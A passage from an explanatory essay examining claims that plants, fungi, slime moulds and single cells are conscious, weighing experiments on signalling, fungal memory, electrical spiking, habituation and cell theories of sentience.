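Trewavas also argues from integrated information theory, and this argument does not depend on redefining a word. The theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another, and it does not require neurons. Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much the whole system determines about its own past and future beyond what its parts determine separately. Suppose two switches update once a second. If each copies its own last state, each determines one bit about its next state, and the pair determines two, so in a simplified version of the measure Φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. If each copies the other's last state, neither switch's state predicts its own next state, but the pair still determines both, so Φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2. The full theory uses a more complicated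 measure and, among overlapping systems, attributes consciousness only to the one with the highest Φ.

Trewavas applies the theory to meristems, the regions at the tips of roots and shoots where cells divide. If someone cuts a meristem in half lengthwise, neither half works until it has regenerated, and the plant then has two tips. Trewavas says this is to be expected of a region with integrated information. He suggests that the integration comes from waves of calcium, electrical fields and mechanical connections between cells.

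A bicycle wheel also stops working when it is cut in half, so the test is far too easy to pass. Nobody has calculated Φ for a meristem. If each cell had a higher Φ than the whole tip, the theory would imply that the cells were conscious and the tip was not. The theory is controversial, partly because it implies that a simple grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a person. Someone who accepts it has good reason to investigate whether plants are conscious, but not yet to believe that they are.

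### Slow signals

Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed reply to the case for plant consciousness in *Debunking a myth*, where they answer twelve claims made by its supporters. One is that every living cell is conscious. Several others concern electrical signals, which travel through plants along the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar. The table gives the paper's figures for the speed of each signal and the time it would take to travel one metre.

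| Signal | Speed in metres per second | Time to travel one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Animal action potentials | 0.5 to 100 | 0.01 to 2 seconds |
| Slow injury signals in human nerves | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 seconds |
| Plant action potentials | 0.04 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 25 seconds |
| Plant wound signals | About 0.001 | About 17 minutes |

The two sides mostly agree about how fast electrical signals travel in plants. Trewavas cites measurements by the Indian physicist Jagadish Chandra Bose of 0.12 to 0.4 metres per second, well within the range that Mallatt and colleagues give for plant action potentials. Slow signals alone do not rule out experience, since a slow organism might have slow experiences.

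Animal nerves convey detail by firing many uniform pulses in quick succession, which a plant's wound signals cannot do. When a caterpillar bites a leaf, the wound signal weakens as it travels, varies in strength and may last more than five minutes. The plant cannot produce another for at least ten minutes, and sometimes for hours. Plant action potentials are more regular, but they release salts from cells and seem mainly to control water pressure, for example when the pores in a leaf close.

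Mallatt and colleagues also point out that brain regions involved in consciousness constantly send signals back and forth, and that nobody has detected such electrical feedback in plants. They acknowledge that researchers know much less about electrical signals in plants than in animals, so they may yet find it. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* argues that the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to describe it. Both accept, for instance, that a wound in thale cress sends waves of calcium to distant leaves, but they disagree about whether to call this cognition or physiology. Much of the debate is similarly about description, but whether plants have electrical feedback is a question for experiment.

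Baluška and others propose that plants have a brain in a zone just behind the root tip, but in maize all the cells there leave and are replaced about every 4.7 hours. Mallatt and colleagues think no stable network could form under these conditions. Calvo and Trewavas's view does not depend on a root brain, because they think a plant could process information throughout its body.

Mallatt and colleagues also deny that plants plan ahead. They say plants only follow trails of light, chemicals or moisture, whereas certain jumping spiders looked at prey from the top of a cylinder, climbed down to where they could no longer see it, and usually chose the route that led to it. One possible exception is a mallow, *Lavatera cretica*, which turns its leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise and keeps doing so for several days without sunlight. An internal clock and a stored direction could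 explain this, but the plant is not following a trail. The pea experiment would be another exception if someone managed to repeat it, since there was no light to follow on the last day.

### Emotion without feeling

In *Plant emotion revisited*, Forsman and Jussila (2026) accept that plants have something like emotion but deny that they feel it. They searched a large database of scientific publications for work on plant emotions and feelings and found only eleven relevant articles. They propose the term *emotus plantarum* for the signals a plant uses to coordinate its responses to good and bad conditions. They argue that emotion in animals directs attention, memory and decisions, and that much of this happens without awareness. Plants could have a system with a similar role even though they have no brain.

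Their proposal includes no new experiments, and a sceptic could ask why the word "signalling" is not enough. The proposal is still useful because it separates the claim that a plant responds to drought in ways that help it survive from the claim that drought feels bad to it. Supporters of plant consciousness often combine these claims.

### Two criteria that do not require a self

Mallatt and colleagues say what they would accept as evidence of phenomenal consciousness, and they explicitly do not require self-awareness, mirror recognition or memories of one's own past. They can therefore deny that plants are conscious without requiring a human-like self-model.

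Mallatt and colleagues' first criterion, for feelings such as pleasure and distress, is an advanced ability to learn from reward and punishment. An organism must learn a wholly new behaviour that involves its whole body, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. This is close to Ginsburg and Jablonka's unlimited associative learning. Simpler learning is not enough, because an isolated spinal cord can do it and presumably feels nothing. In one experiment, researchers cut a rat's spinal cord and trained the part below the cut, which was no longer connected to the brain, to associate one shock with another. In another, the cord learned to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks.

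The second criterion, for experiences of the world, is that an organism uses several senses to map its surroundings and its body. In the human visual system, for example, neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring cells at each stage on the way to the cortex. A map of the body is close to a bodily self-model. Mallatt and colleagues may therefore require a modest kind of self after all, but a crab could have it.

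Vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives meet both criteria, and plants meet neither. Mallatt and colleagues treat this agreement between the criteria as support for their conclusion, but the support is weak because both criteria pick out animals with large, centralised nervous systems.

### Do the criteria favour animals?

Gagliano has objected to this kind of test before. When Taiz and colleagues argued that consciousness requires a complex brain, she responded that scientists cannot uncritically apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants (Mongabay, *Are plants conscious*, 2019).

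Her complaint is fair about some details. Requiring new whole-body behaviour suits organisms that move around, but a plant cannot walk to a lever. Mallatt and colleagues say their criteria have little to do with movement as such, but their own example is a rat crossing a cage. They chose learning from reward because it accompanies emotion in humans, and they describe sensory maps in the form found in nervous systems.

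However, the criteria do more than list things that animals do. They exclude sponges, jellyfish and roundworms, and they include insects, whose brains are very unlike ours. Researchers could also adapt them to plants. They could reward a vine with light whenever it made a movement that vines do not normally make, and see whether it made that movement more often and then combined it with others. Maps could in principle consist of chemicals instead of nerve signals. If plants passed tests like these, Mallatt and colleagues would have to explain why a nervous system still mattered.

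Failing the tests may not show that an organism lacks experience. Pecere quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who warns against arguing that an animal feels nothing because humans can unconsciously do everything it does. The experiments on unconscious action in humans involved people who were conscious at the time, so they do not show that a creature could do everything unconsciously. The same caution applies to the spinal cord and to plants. Plants may therefore have experiences, but this argument is not evidence that they do.

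Godfrey-Smith doubts that plants have experiences, for a reason that does not depend on learning or maps. He thinks a plant is partly an individual and partly a community of stems and shoots that send one another signals. Trewavas similarly says that a mature plant contains many connected, conscious meristems. An oak has thousands of growing tips, so anyone who thinks it feels something has to say whether the tree has one experience, thousands, or both.

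## Fungi: memory, choice and electrical spikes in the mycelium

A fungus has even less of a centre than an oak. The mushroom is only its fruiting body. The rest is a mycelium, a network of microscopic threads called hyphae that grow through soil, wood or other food. Some biologists think a mycelium can remember and make decisions, and a few think it is conscious.

### How a network of threads moves

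Hyphae grow at their tips, branch, and can fuse when they meet. In many fungi, cross-walls divide the hyphae into compartments, and a pore in each wall lets fluid through. Small plugs close the pores after an injury or under stress such as heat or starvation.

Some forest fungi bundle parallel hyphae into cords that carry nutrients between logs, twigs and fallen leaves. *Ecological memory and relocation decisions in fungal mycelial networks* (Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy, 2019) reports that carbon in one such fungus travelled 18 centimetres in 20 minutes in the laboratory. On a forest floor, phosphorus travelled at least 75 centimetres in five days. When the fungus finds a large piece of wood, the cords leading to it thicken, while hyphae elsewhere often die back. A mycelium can therefore move by growing in a new place and withdrawing from the old one.

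### Staying in the old wood or leaving it

Fukasawa and colleagues studied when this happens in *Phanerochaete velutina*, a wood-rotting fungus common in British forests. They let it colonise beech blocks of 0.5, 2 or 4 cubic centimetres and put each block on a tray of forest soil. Once the hyphae had grown about 6 centimetres, they placed a fresh block at the hyphae's edge, in one of six sizes from 0.5 to 36 cubic centimetres. They set up ten trays for each of the 18 size combinations. After 48 days, they moved the old blocks to fresh soil to see whether the fungus would still grow out of them.

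It grew out of 67 per cent of them. If the new block had measured 16 or 36 cubic centimetres, the old one seldom produced growth, whatever its size. If the new block had measured 2 cubic centimetres or less, every old block of 2 or 4 cubic centimetres produced growth. The threshold for the new block's size lay between 4 and 16 cubic centimetres for all three sizes of old block, although the researchers had expected the fungus to respond to the relative sizes of the two blocks.

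The researchers call this a decision to migrate, but colonising a large block probably takes more nutrients and so may simply drain the old one, without any process that compares the two. They also did not try to culture the fungus from the old blocks that produced no growth, so some of it may have survived inside them.

In a follow-up study, *Timing of Resource Addition Affects the Migration Behavior of Wood Decomposer Fungal Mycelia*, Fukasawa and Kaga (2021) kept the blocks the same size and varied how long they waited before adding a new one. When they added it after 14 days, *P. velutina* and a second species, *Pholiota brunnescens*, later regrew from every old block and every new one. When they added it after 98 days, 7 of the 20 mycelia regrew only from the new block. The old blocks had by then lost much more of their weight, and the researchers suggest that the fungi may recognise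 how much food is left. But a fungus in a used-up block also has less to grow with, and 9 of the 20 did not regrow from either block.

### Which way the food was

The 2019 experiment also produced the best-known evidence of memory in a mycelium. On fresh soil, where the fungus had no trail to follow, the old blocks tended to regrow more hyphae from the side that had faced the new block. Blocks whose first growth had been more lopsided also had more lopsided regrowth. However, when the researchers tested each combination of block sizes separately, the difference was significant in only two.

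Fukasawa and colleagues had no trays without a new block, and there was more open soil on the side where they put the wood. They therefore claim only that the fungus remembered which way it had been growing. They also acknowledge that more hyphae may simply have built up inside that side of the block. They would still call this memory, because brains also store memories partly through changes in the structure of their networks. By that standard, a hedge that grows back unevenly after being clipped on one side would also have a memory.

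In the follow-up, *P. brunnescens* regrew more strongly from the side that had faced the new wood, but *P. velutina*, the species tested in the original study, showed no significant preference.

Parise, De Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental approach to study foraging memory in ectomycorrhizal mycelium*, tried to rule out an uneven build-up of hyphae. They used *Laccaria bicolor*, a fungus that lives on tree roots and exchanges nutrients with the tree. They grew it in dishes of jelly with half a dried pea on one side, on both sides or on neither. Two weeks later they cut a small plug from the centre of each colony and put it on fresh jelly, where the hyphae had to grow down through the plug before they could spread. If *A* is the area of new growth on the side where the pea had been, and *B* is the area on the other side, the measure of asymmetry is

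(*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*)

A score of 1 would mean that all growth was towards the pea's old position, and 0 that growth was even. The average scores stayed between −0.05 and 0.05 throughout the 27 days of measurements, so there was no sign of memory. But the fungus had not grown towards the pea even when the pea was there, so it may have had no direction to remember. It was also growing without a tree, which might normally serve as its point of reference.

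On full-strength jelly, the colonies that had been near a pea formed about 13 raised ridges each, compared with about 7 in the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment and moved only the fungus, leaving the old jelly behind. A chemical from the pea had probably soaked into the jelly and travelled with the plug, which could explain the extra ridges without any memory in the fungus.

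Yeasts, which are single-celled fungi, also show evidence of simpler memory. Parise and colleagues cite an experiment in which yeast cells responded less strongly to a sudden rise in the concentration of their surroundings if they had already been through one.

### A week-long rhythm

If a mycelium stores information, electrical activity might help spread it. Fukasawa, Akai and colleagues (2024), in *Electrical integrity and week-long oscillation in fungal mycelia*, recorded voltages for 104 days in six dishes of *P. brunnescens*, three of them containing a block of pine. After day 63, the voltage at the wood began to rise and fall about once every seven days, the longest electrical rhythm recorded in a fungus.

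The researchers also tested whether the voltage at one electrode helped predict later voltages at another. During the first 60 days, the voltage at the wood predicted the others especially well in two of the three dishes with wood. In the third, the voltages at most electrodes predicted one another. Fukasawa and colleagues suggest that the hyphae in the wood acted as a temporary pacemaker for the whole mycelium, and that this could be a mechanism of memory.

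The experiment used few dishes and did not test memory. The voltages probably reflect the movement and release of nutrients and waste, so food entering the network at the wood could produce the same pattern without carrying any message. The predictive links also faded as the weekly rhythm began, perhaps because most of the fungus had moved into the wood.

### The "language of fungi"

Andrew Adamatzky, a computer scientist in Bristol, has made much stronger claims about electrical activity. *Language of fungi derived from their electrical spiking activity* (Adamatzky, 2022) reports recordings from four species. He pushed pairs of needle electrodes, 1 to 2 centimetres apart, into fruiting bodies or into material full of hyphae, and logged the voltage between them once a second. He recorded one species for a day and a half and the others for about five days. A program marked a spike wherever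 the voltage differed enough from the average of the surrounding readings.

Adamatzky grouped the spikes into "words", putting two successive spikes in the same word if the gap between them was no longer than a threshold. He tried two thresholds, the species' average gap and twice that average. A word's length is the number of spikes in it.

| Species | Spikes | Average gap in minutes | Word length, lower threshold | Word length, higher threshold |
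|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar fungus | 881 | 116 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Enoki | 958 | 102 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Split gill | 530 | 41 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Ghost fungus | 1,117 | 92 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

He compares these lengths with the average word length, which is 4.8 letters in English and 6 in Russian. He also reports a vocabulary of up to 50 words, which newspapers repeated. But he classifies words only by length, so this means the groups of spikes came in up to 50 different sizes.

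The match with human languages depends on the threshold, since doubling it roughly doubles the length of the words. Random spikes would also produce words of similar length. Suppose spikes occur at random with an average gap *a*, and the threshold is *θ*. The chance that a gap is long enough to end a word is e^(−*θ*/*a*), so the average word contains

e^(*θ*/*a*)

spikes. This is about 2.7 for the lower threshold and 7.4 for the higher one. At the lower threshold, the fungal words are somewhat longer than this, so the spikes probably do come in bursts. But earthquakes also come in bursts, and nobody takes them for speech.

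Adamatzky calls the language "speculative" and his way of classifying words primitive. According to a news report, *Identifying the basic structure of the language of fungi* (2022), he accepts that the spikes may have nothing to do with communication but maintains that they are not random.

### Noise, growth or messages?

Michael Blatt, a critic of claims that plants are conscious, replied with the linguist Geoffrey Pullum and others in *Does electrical activity in fungi function as a language?* (2024). They argue that the voltages are probably not biological, and that even if they were, grouping them into words would not be evidence of a language.

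Language Log's *Mushroom language?* quotes critics who give an example of how electrodes can mislead. In the 1970s the polygraph expert Cleve Backster put electrodes into yogurt, detected large voltage changes and took them for communication between bacteria. Small vibrations, or a slow drift of the electrode's tip, can produce such changes in yogurt and could do the same in a fungus. The critics also object that a language needs rules for combining words, and that splitting a recording into groups does not supply any.

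Later experiments partly answer the first objection. Buffi, Giangaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of electrical signals in fungal mycelia in response to external stimuli*, grew the mould *Fusarium oxysporum* on flat gold electrodes inside a metal box that blocks outside interference. The electrical signal was about 17 times as strong in the 24 pairs of electrodes with the fungus as in the eight pairs without it. A poison that stops cells making proteins reduced the signal by 74 per cent compared with water, but the difference was not statistically significant because only three pairs received each treatment.

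*Microelectrode array measurements of fungal mycelium reveal growth-associated electrical activity* (Ablonczy, Patranabish and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. The researchers let *Ganoderma lucidum*, a bracket fungus, grow across a grid of 59 tiny electrodes. Electrical activity rose at each electrode as the growing edge arrived and fell after it had passed. A grid without fungus showed no such spikes. Adding bleach to a colony briefly raised the voltages, but within two hours they had fallen to about the level recorded before the fungus grew across the grid.

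So fungi probably do produce electrical spikes. But the spikes in these experiments lasted seconds or less, while Adamatzky's were typically about an hour or two apart, and his recordings could still contain a lot of noise. A biological signal also doesn't have to be a message. Ions flow through the tips of growing hyphae, which may be enough to explain why the spikes follow growth. Ablonczy and colleagues found no signalling mechanism and avoid calling the spikes action potentials, and Buffi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signals they recorded carry information. Researchers could test this by blocking the spikes in one part of a mycelium and checking whether a distant part stops responding to something it normally responds to. None of this work answers the objection to calling the spikes a language.

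### Claims of a fungal mind

The mycologist Nicholas Money argued in a 2021 article, "Hyphal and mycelial consciousness", that fungi have a kind of mind. He cites the sensitivity of hyphae to their surroundings and evidence of memory and decision-making, and he places these abilities on a spectrum with human consciousness. A mycelium is conscious in the broad sense that it senses, evaluates and responds. The wood-block experiments cannot show whether it also feels anything, because a flow of nutrients and an uneven spread of hyphae could explain most of their results.

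Schumann, Adamatzky and colleagues (2024), in *Fungi as Turing automata with oracles*, reach a similar conclusion through mathematics. They represent a mycelium as a grid of compartments, each holding a number of particles. When a compartment is full, it loses one particle through each open pore and gains one from each full neighbour with an open pore towards it. If it holds *x* particles, loses α and gains β, its new total is

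*x*′ = *x* − α + β

Favourable conditions open the pores and harmful ones close them, which changes how the grid computes. Schumann and colleagues treat the unpredictable series of outside conditions as the fungus's "oracle", a computer science term for an imaginary source that a machine can consult for answers it could not calculate itself. They define a system as minimally conscious if it can solve problems that no fixed procedure solves. One of their examples is making coffee in a friend's kitchen for the first time. They also count a reaction as conscious if the organism responds jointly to two unrelated stimuli. They conclude that a mycelium has a "minimum volume of consciousness".

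Biologists have observed that the pores open and close. The consciousness comes from the definitions. A garden watering system with valves that open in dry weather and close in rain also has an unpredictable "oracle" that changes how it works, and it responds jointly to the weather and the timer. Their definition of self-awareness is even easier to satisfy. It depends on a state *ē* that absorbs any response *a* combined with it:

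*a* ∘ *ē* = *ē*

In the model, this is a row in which every compartment is full. The row behaves like a full bathtub, which stays full when someone adds more water.

Schumann and colleagues present no new data, and their experiments on living fungi are still planned. They cite an earlier study by Adamatzky and Antoni Gandia, in which chloroform reduced a mycelium's electrical activity, and take this as a sign of minimal consciousness. But this result, like the ether experiments on flytraps, shows only that the chemical disrupts processes in living cells.

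### Does a mycelium represent itself?

Trewavas (2016), in *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants*, argues that an organism aware of the outside world must also be aware of itself, and he takes self-recognition as evidence of this. His example is the slime mould *Physarum*, which is not a fungus, but fungi can recognise themselves too. Hyphae from the same individual can fuse and share their contents, and genetically identical mycelia can synchronise their rhythms of nutrient transport after they fuse. When hyphae from two genetically different individuals of a species fuse, the joined cells often die.

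This kind of recognition requires only that molecules match where two hyphae meet. Red blood cells clump when mixed with serum from an incompatible donor, though the serum contains no model of the donor. A match between two hyphae likewise carries no information about the mycelium's size, position or activity, so it does not amount to a bodily self-model.

The record of past growth comes closer to a self-model, because it concerns the fungus's own body and affects what the fungus does next. But if the record is just more hyphae on one side of a block, it is part of the body and does not represent it. A representation can be wrong, as the hoverfly's prediction was when the fly's head was upside down. To test for this in a fungus, researchers would first have to even out the hyphae on both sides of the old block. If the fungus still grew more in the old direction, they could look for the chemical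 or electrical state that stored that direction. Reversing that state should then make the fungus grow the wrong way, even though its body had not changed.

Another test could use the acid that wood-rotting fungi release. Researchers could check whether a fungus responds less to its own acid than to the same amount added from a pipette, as the roundworm responds less to its own carbon dioxide. They would also have to show that the difference depends on an internal signal about how much acid the fungus is releasing, rather than on where the acid is or how quickly it builds up. Nobody seems to have tried either experiment.

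The hyphae in a new block of wood may come to dominate the rest of the mycelium for a time, which is a little like one signal winning a competition in a brain. Graziano would not call this attention, because he reserves the word for nervous systems. Even if it counted as attention, an attention schema would require a second set of signals that represented, and helped control, which part was dominant. Researchers could look for such a signal by altering a candidate, without moving any food, and checking whether dominance shifted to another part. There is no evidence of such a signal, or of anything like a reflective self-model, in any fungus.

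It is also unclear which body a fungal self-model would represent. In the wood-block experiments, the researchers cut one mycelium in two, and both halves often went on growing. Two identical mycelia can also fuse into one. A self-model would have to track these changes, or each part of the network might have its own. Even if a fungus passed the acid test, it would have about as much of a self-model as the roundworm has, and Klein and Barron consider that too little for experience.

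## Slime moulds and single cells: is all life sentient?

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* creeps through leaf litter, eating bacteria and yeasts. It looks like a fungus, but its yellow body, which can cover 900 square centimetres, is one cell with millions of nuclei. It has no nervous system, yet it can solve mazes and learn to tolerate bitter chemicals. A few scientists think it also has feelings, because they think every living cell does, including the simplest bacterium.

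### How one cell solves a maze

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould spread through a small maze with food in two places. It gradually withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube joined the two pieces of food by the shortest path.

Reid (2023) explains in *Thoughts from the forest floor* how this probably works. Every part of the cell contracts and relaxes rhythmically, which pushes fluid back and forth through a network of tubes. Food makes the nearby parts pulse faster, sending waves of contraction through the rest of the cell. Tubes grow thicker when they carry a lot of fluid and shrink when they carry little. The shortest route can carry the most fluid, so it survives without any part of the cell having to compare the routes. In a harder maze, with more than 32,000 possible routes, the slime mould often settled on a longer one.

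The slime mould leaves a trail of slime and usually avoids ground that already has slime on it. This helps it escape from a U-shaped trap, but not if researchers have coated the whole surface with slime. Reid describes the trail as a memory stored outside the body. The slime mould also avoids the trails of its clones, so the trail marks explored ground and does not represent the slime mould itself.

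*Physarum* also makes trade-offs. It normally avoids bright light, and will choose poorer food in the dark over better food in the light unless the better food is at least five times as concentrated. Food makes the cell more fluid and light makes it stiffer, so these opposing effects could produce the trade-off without any feeling of temptation or fear.

### Getting used to quinine

Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, tested whether *Physarum* can learn to ignore a repellent. Each slime mould had to cross a 13-millimetre bridge of jelly to reach food, once a day for five days. The jelly was plain for 200 slime moulds, contained quinine for 140 and caffeine for 70. Both chemicals repel *Physarum*, but the doses were too low to harm it.

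On the first day, slime moulds with a plain bridge took about an hour to set out and about an hour to cross. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours, then took four hours to cross, in a thin strand that touched as little of the jelly as possible. Over the five days, they came to cross twice as fast and in a broader strand. Caffeine mainly delayed the start. Slime moulds facing it waited almost five hours on the first day, but less on later days.

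On the sixth day, the researchers gave some of the slime moulds the other repellent. Those used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as slime moulds that had never been exposed to either chemical, and those used to caffeine likewise avoided quinine. The slime moulds were therefore not just tired or generally less sensitive. After two days of plain bridges, the aversion to quinine had fully returned and the aversion to caffeine had partly returned.

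This is good evidence of habituation. But Boisseau and colleagues infer from the lack of carry-over that the change happens in the cell's sensors rather than at a central level. The slime mould therefore need not have formed an overall judgement that bitter things are harmless.

Later experiments suggest where the memory might be. According to Reid, slime moulds that get used to salt absorb some of it and carry it in their fluid. However, another laboratory found that repeated exposure made slime moulds avoid salt more, perhaps because too much had built up inside them. The tubes may matter too. Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, found that the tube network changed from a branching tree to a mesh as slime moulds got used to quinine. When the researchers cut the mesh and let it heal, the slime moulds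 lost some of their habituation.

### Passing on a habit by fusion

Two slime moulds can fuse into one. In *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) fused slime moulds habituated to a repellent with untrained ones, then offered them a bridge containing the repellent. The fused cells behaved as if habituated, even when most of the original slime moulds were untrained, but only if the fusion had lasted long enough. A photograph published by CNRS, the French national research organisation, shows a vein forming where two slime moulds touch.

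Vogel and Dussutour describe this as an untrained slime mould acquiring a learned behaviour from a trained one. Reid objects that after fusion there is only one slime mould, containing the mixed fluids of both. If the memory is partly a chemical in the fluid, mixing would spread it through the fused slime mould. That would still transfer stored information, but it would not require one slime mould to represent what another had experienced.

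### Propofol in the maze

Propofol makes surgical patients unconscious and blocks the formation of memories. Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, tested its effect on slime moulds in a maze with five forks in a row. They put an oat flake in the left arm of each of the first four forks and nothing at the fifth. They soaked the flakes in propofol dissolved in an oily liquid for 50 runs, and in the liquid alone for another 50. The table gives the probability that a slime mould turned left.

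| Fork | Oat flake on the left? | Liquid alone | Propofol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Yes | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Third | Yes | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Fourth | Yes | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Fifth | No | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The researchers suggest that the slime moulds learned to turn left and that propofol weakened this learning. But the second, third and fourth forks had food on the left, so the slime moulds may have been following chemicals from the oats. At the fifth fork, the only one that tested memory without food, they showed no significant preference even without propofol. The researchers think the slime moulds may have been full by then.

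Propofol also repels *Physarum*. In 30 runs without food, 75 per cent of the slime moulds chose an arm containing the liquid alone over an arm containing propofol. Kippenberger and colleagues therefore acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the drug impaired memory or just made the oats unattractive. Even if it did impair memory, this would not show that the slime mould had been conscious, for the same reason that ether's effect on a flytrap does not show that the plant had been.

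### Stentor, Paramecium and amoebae

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that attaches itself to pond plants and sweeps in food with tiny hairs. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what one did when he kept releasing an irritating powder near its mouth. It bent away, then reversed the beating of its hairs, then contracted towards its base. After contracting several times, it let go and swam off. A 1967 attempt to repeat this failed, but it used a different species. In 2019 Joseph Dexter and colleagues used the right species and tiny plastic beads, and found the same general order of responses, although individual cells often skipped steps. After a cell had contracted, whether it contracted again or let go was about as predictable as a coin toss.

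*Stentor* can also learn to ignore a harmless touch. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* links this learning to switches between distinct cell states. *Stentor*'s avoidance is more than a fixed reflex, because its response to the same irritation depends on what it has already done. But a washing machine's response to a full drum of water also depends on which stage of its cycle it has reached, so such a sequence is weak evidence of volition and even weaker evidence of feeling.

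Whether single cells can learn by association is more controversial. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a swimming cell that eats them. The cells later gathered around the bare wire. A critic replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted the cells. *Bioluminescence and Photoreception in Unicellular Organisms* describes Gelber's work as recently rehabilitated.

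The only published claim of associative learning in *Physarum* rests on slime moulds that moved towards the cold after finding food in a cold place, while untrained ones avoided it. They may just have got used to the cold. The evidence from amoebae is better. In 2019 Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues put amoebae in an electric field, where they normally crawl towards the negative electrode. After the researchers had placed a chemical attractant at the positive electrode, many amoebae crawled towards that electrode even when the attractant was absent. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* argues that several species can be conditioned in this way. Reid cites the amoeba research but thinks that most animal researchers will want stronger evidence before accepting associative learning in organisms without neurons.

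Reid's review belongs to basal cognition, a field that looks for simple forms of memory, learning and decision-making across all living things. Its researchers start with simple organisms and work up to more complex ones. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, uses "cognition" for any adaptive processing of information and points out that even networks of genes can learn associations. He deliberately leaves out conscious experience, so a reader can accept that slime moulds have cognition in his sense without believing that they feel anything.

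### The Cellular Basis of Consciousness

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the botanist František Baluška claim that sentience is as old as life, which Levin avoids claiming. They call their theory the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC). In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues add self-awareness to biopsychism. They hold that all living things, and only living things, are conscious and self-aware and experience what they sense as good or bad.

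Reber and colleagues begin their case with bacteria, which store memories, find their way, make decisions and cooperate in colonies. They find it "simply inconceivable" that mindless mechanisms could produce all this. In their view, each ability would have had to evolve separately, whereas a cell sentient from the start would have had them all. Reber and Baluška have also argued that a cell without sentience could respond only by fixed reflexes and could not have survived in a changing environment.

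The slime mould is a good counterexample to this last argument. Its response to a repellent is flexible, but absorbed chemicals and a rearranged network of tubes may be enough to explain that flexibility. Calling the first cells sentient also does not explain how their abilities evolved. A sentient bacterium would still need receptors to detect sugar and some chemical means of remembering how much there was a moment ago. Biologists have worked out in detail how *E. coli* does both.

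Reber and colleagues' second argument, which they call the "emergentist's dilemma", is a version of the argument from evolutionary continuity. If birds were the first conscious animals, they ask, how did birds become conscious when their ancestors were "dumb as rocks"? Nobody has explained how neurons could produce consciousness, so they conclude that the first cells, from which all life descends, were already conscious.

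They acknowledge a dilemma of their own, because they must explain how the first conscious cell arose from unconscious chemicals. They expect the answer to involve the cell's membrane, receptors and internal skeleton. Placing the origin of consciousness in the first cells moves the problem back more than three billion years without making it easier. The dilemma they raise for other views is also less serious for anyone who thinks experience comes in degrees, since there need not have been a first conscious bird with wholly unconscious parents.

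The argument from descent assumes that consciousness, once it existed, was never lost. Baluška and Reber defend this by saying that evolution rarely discards useful traits. Mallatt and colleagues reply that evolution often does, as when fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes.

### What "self-aware" could mean for a bacterium

Reber and colleagues argue that each cell in a body must "know that it knows" and know that other cells know things too, because trillions of cells could not otherwise cooperate. In a person, knowing that one knows something requires a reflective self-model. For instance, someone who leaves a quiz question blank may know that she has forgotten the answer.

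Bacteria can cooperate without anything comparable. Many species release a signal molecule and change their behaviour when it becomes concentrated enough, which normally means that many cells are present. A bacterium can do this without representing its neighbours as knowing anything, or even detecting which cell released the molecule.

In a weaker sense, "self-aware" could mean that a cell monitors its own condition. Bacteria regulate their internal chemistry, but a heating system also monitors itself when it measures the temperature of its boiler. "Self-aware" could also mean that a cell distinguishes what it causes from what happens to it, as the hoverfly does. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), the philosopher Evan Thompson considers it possible that swimming bacteria sense the consequences of their own movements. If they do, they have a very simple bodily self-model. Thompson sees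 no reason to conclude from this alone that they feel themselves moving.

Reber and colleagues would probably resist such distinctions. They treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, and see this as an advantage because it avoids endless demands for definitions. But it also means that evidence of one can be mistaken for evidence of another. A bacterium that compares two concentrations of sugar shows cognition in Levin's broad sense, but this alone is not evidence that it feels pleasure.

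### Finding the way round corners

Some supporters of cell consciousness argue that a cell can only get through a maze by anticipating where it is going. Mallatt and colleagues answer with an experiment by Luke Tweedy and colleagues, who put amoebae and human cancer cells in small mazes filled with an attractant. The cells broke down the attractant around them. It soon ran out in short dead ends, but more kept arriving through passages that led to a large supply, so the concentration increased in that direction. The cells had created a gradient that led them round corners they had not yet reached.

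Tweedy's experiment removes the need to suppose that the cells planned their route. It does not show that they felt nothing, because they might have experiences that play no part in explaining their movement. People's movements also have physical causes, and nobody concludes from this that people are unconscious. But the mazes, which supporters of cell consciousness had offered as evidence, no longer support their view.

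### Trillions of cells and one person

If every living cell is conscious, so are the cells in a person's liver. Mallatt and colleagues object that brain injuries can reduce a person's consciousness, while the loss of other cells does not. A man who loses a leg loses many cells but can be as conscious as before.

Reber answers that when nervous systems evolved, the body's other cells "turned over" some of their consciousness to the nervous system but also kept their own. He called this speculative, and Mallatt and colleagues think it is probably untestable. It keeps open the possibility that liver cells are conscious, since a person would not notice losing experiences that were never part of their own. But for the same reason, injuries cannot provide evidence that the cells have experiences.

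Reber and colleagues also claim that a human mind combines the consciousness of individual cells. But the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons, and people with severe damage to it are still conscious. What cells are connected to, and how, seems to matter much more for consciousness than their number.

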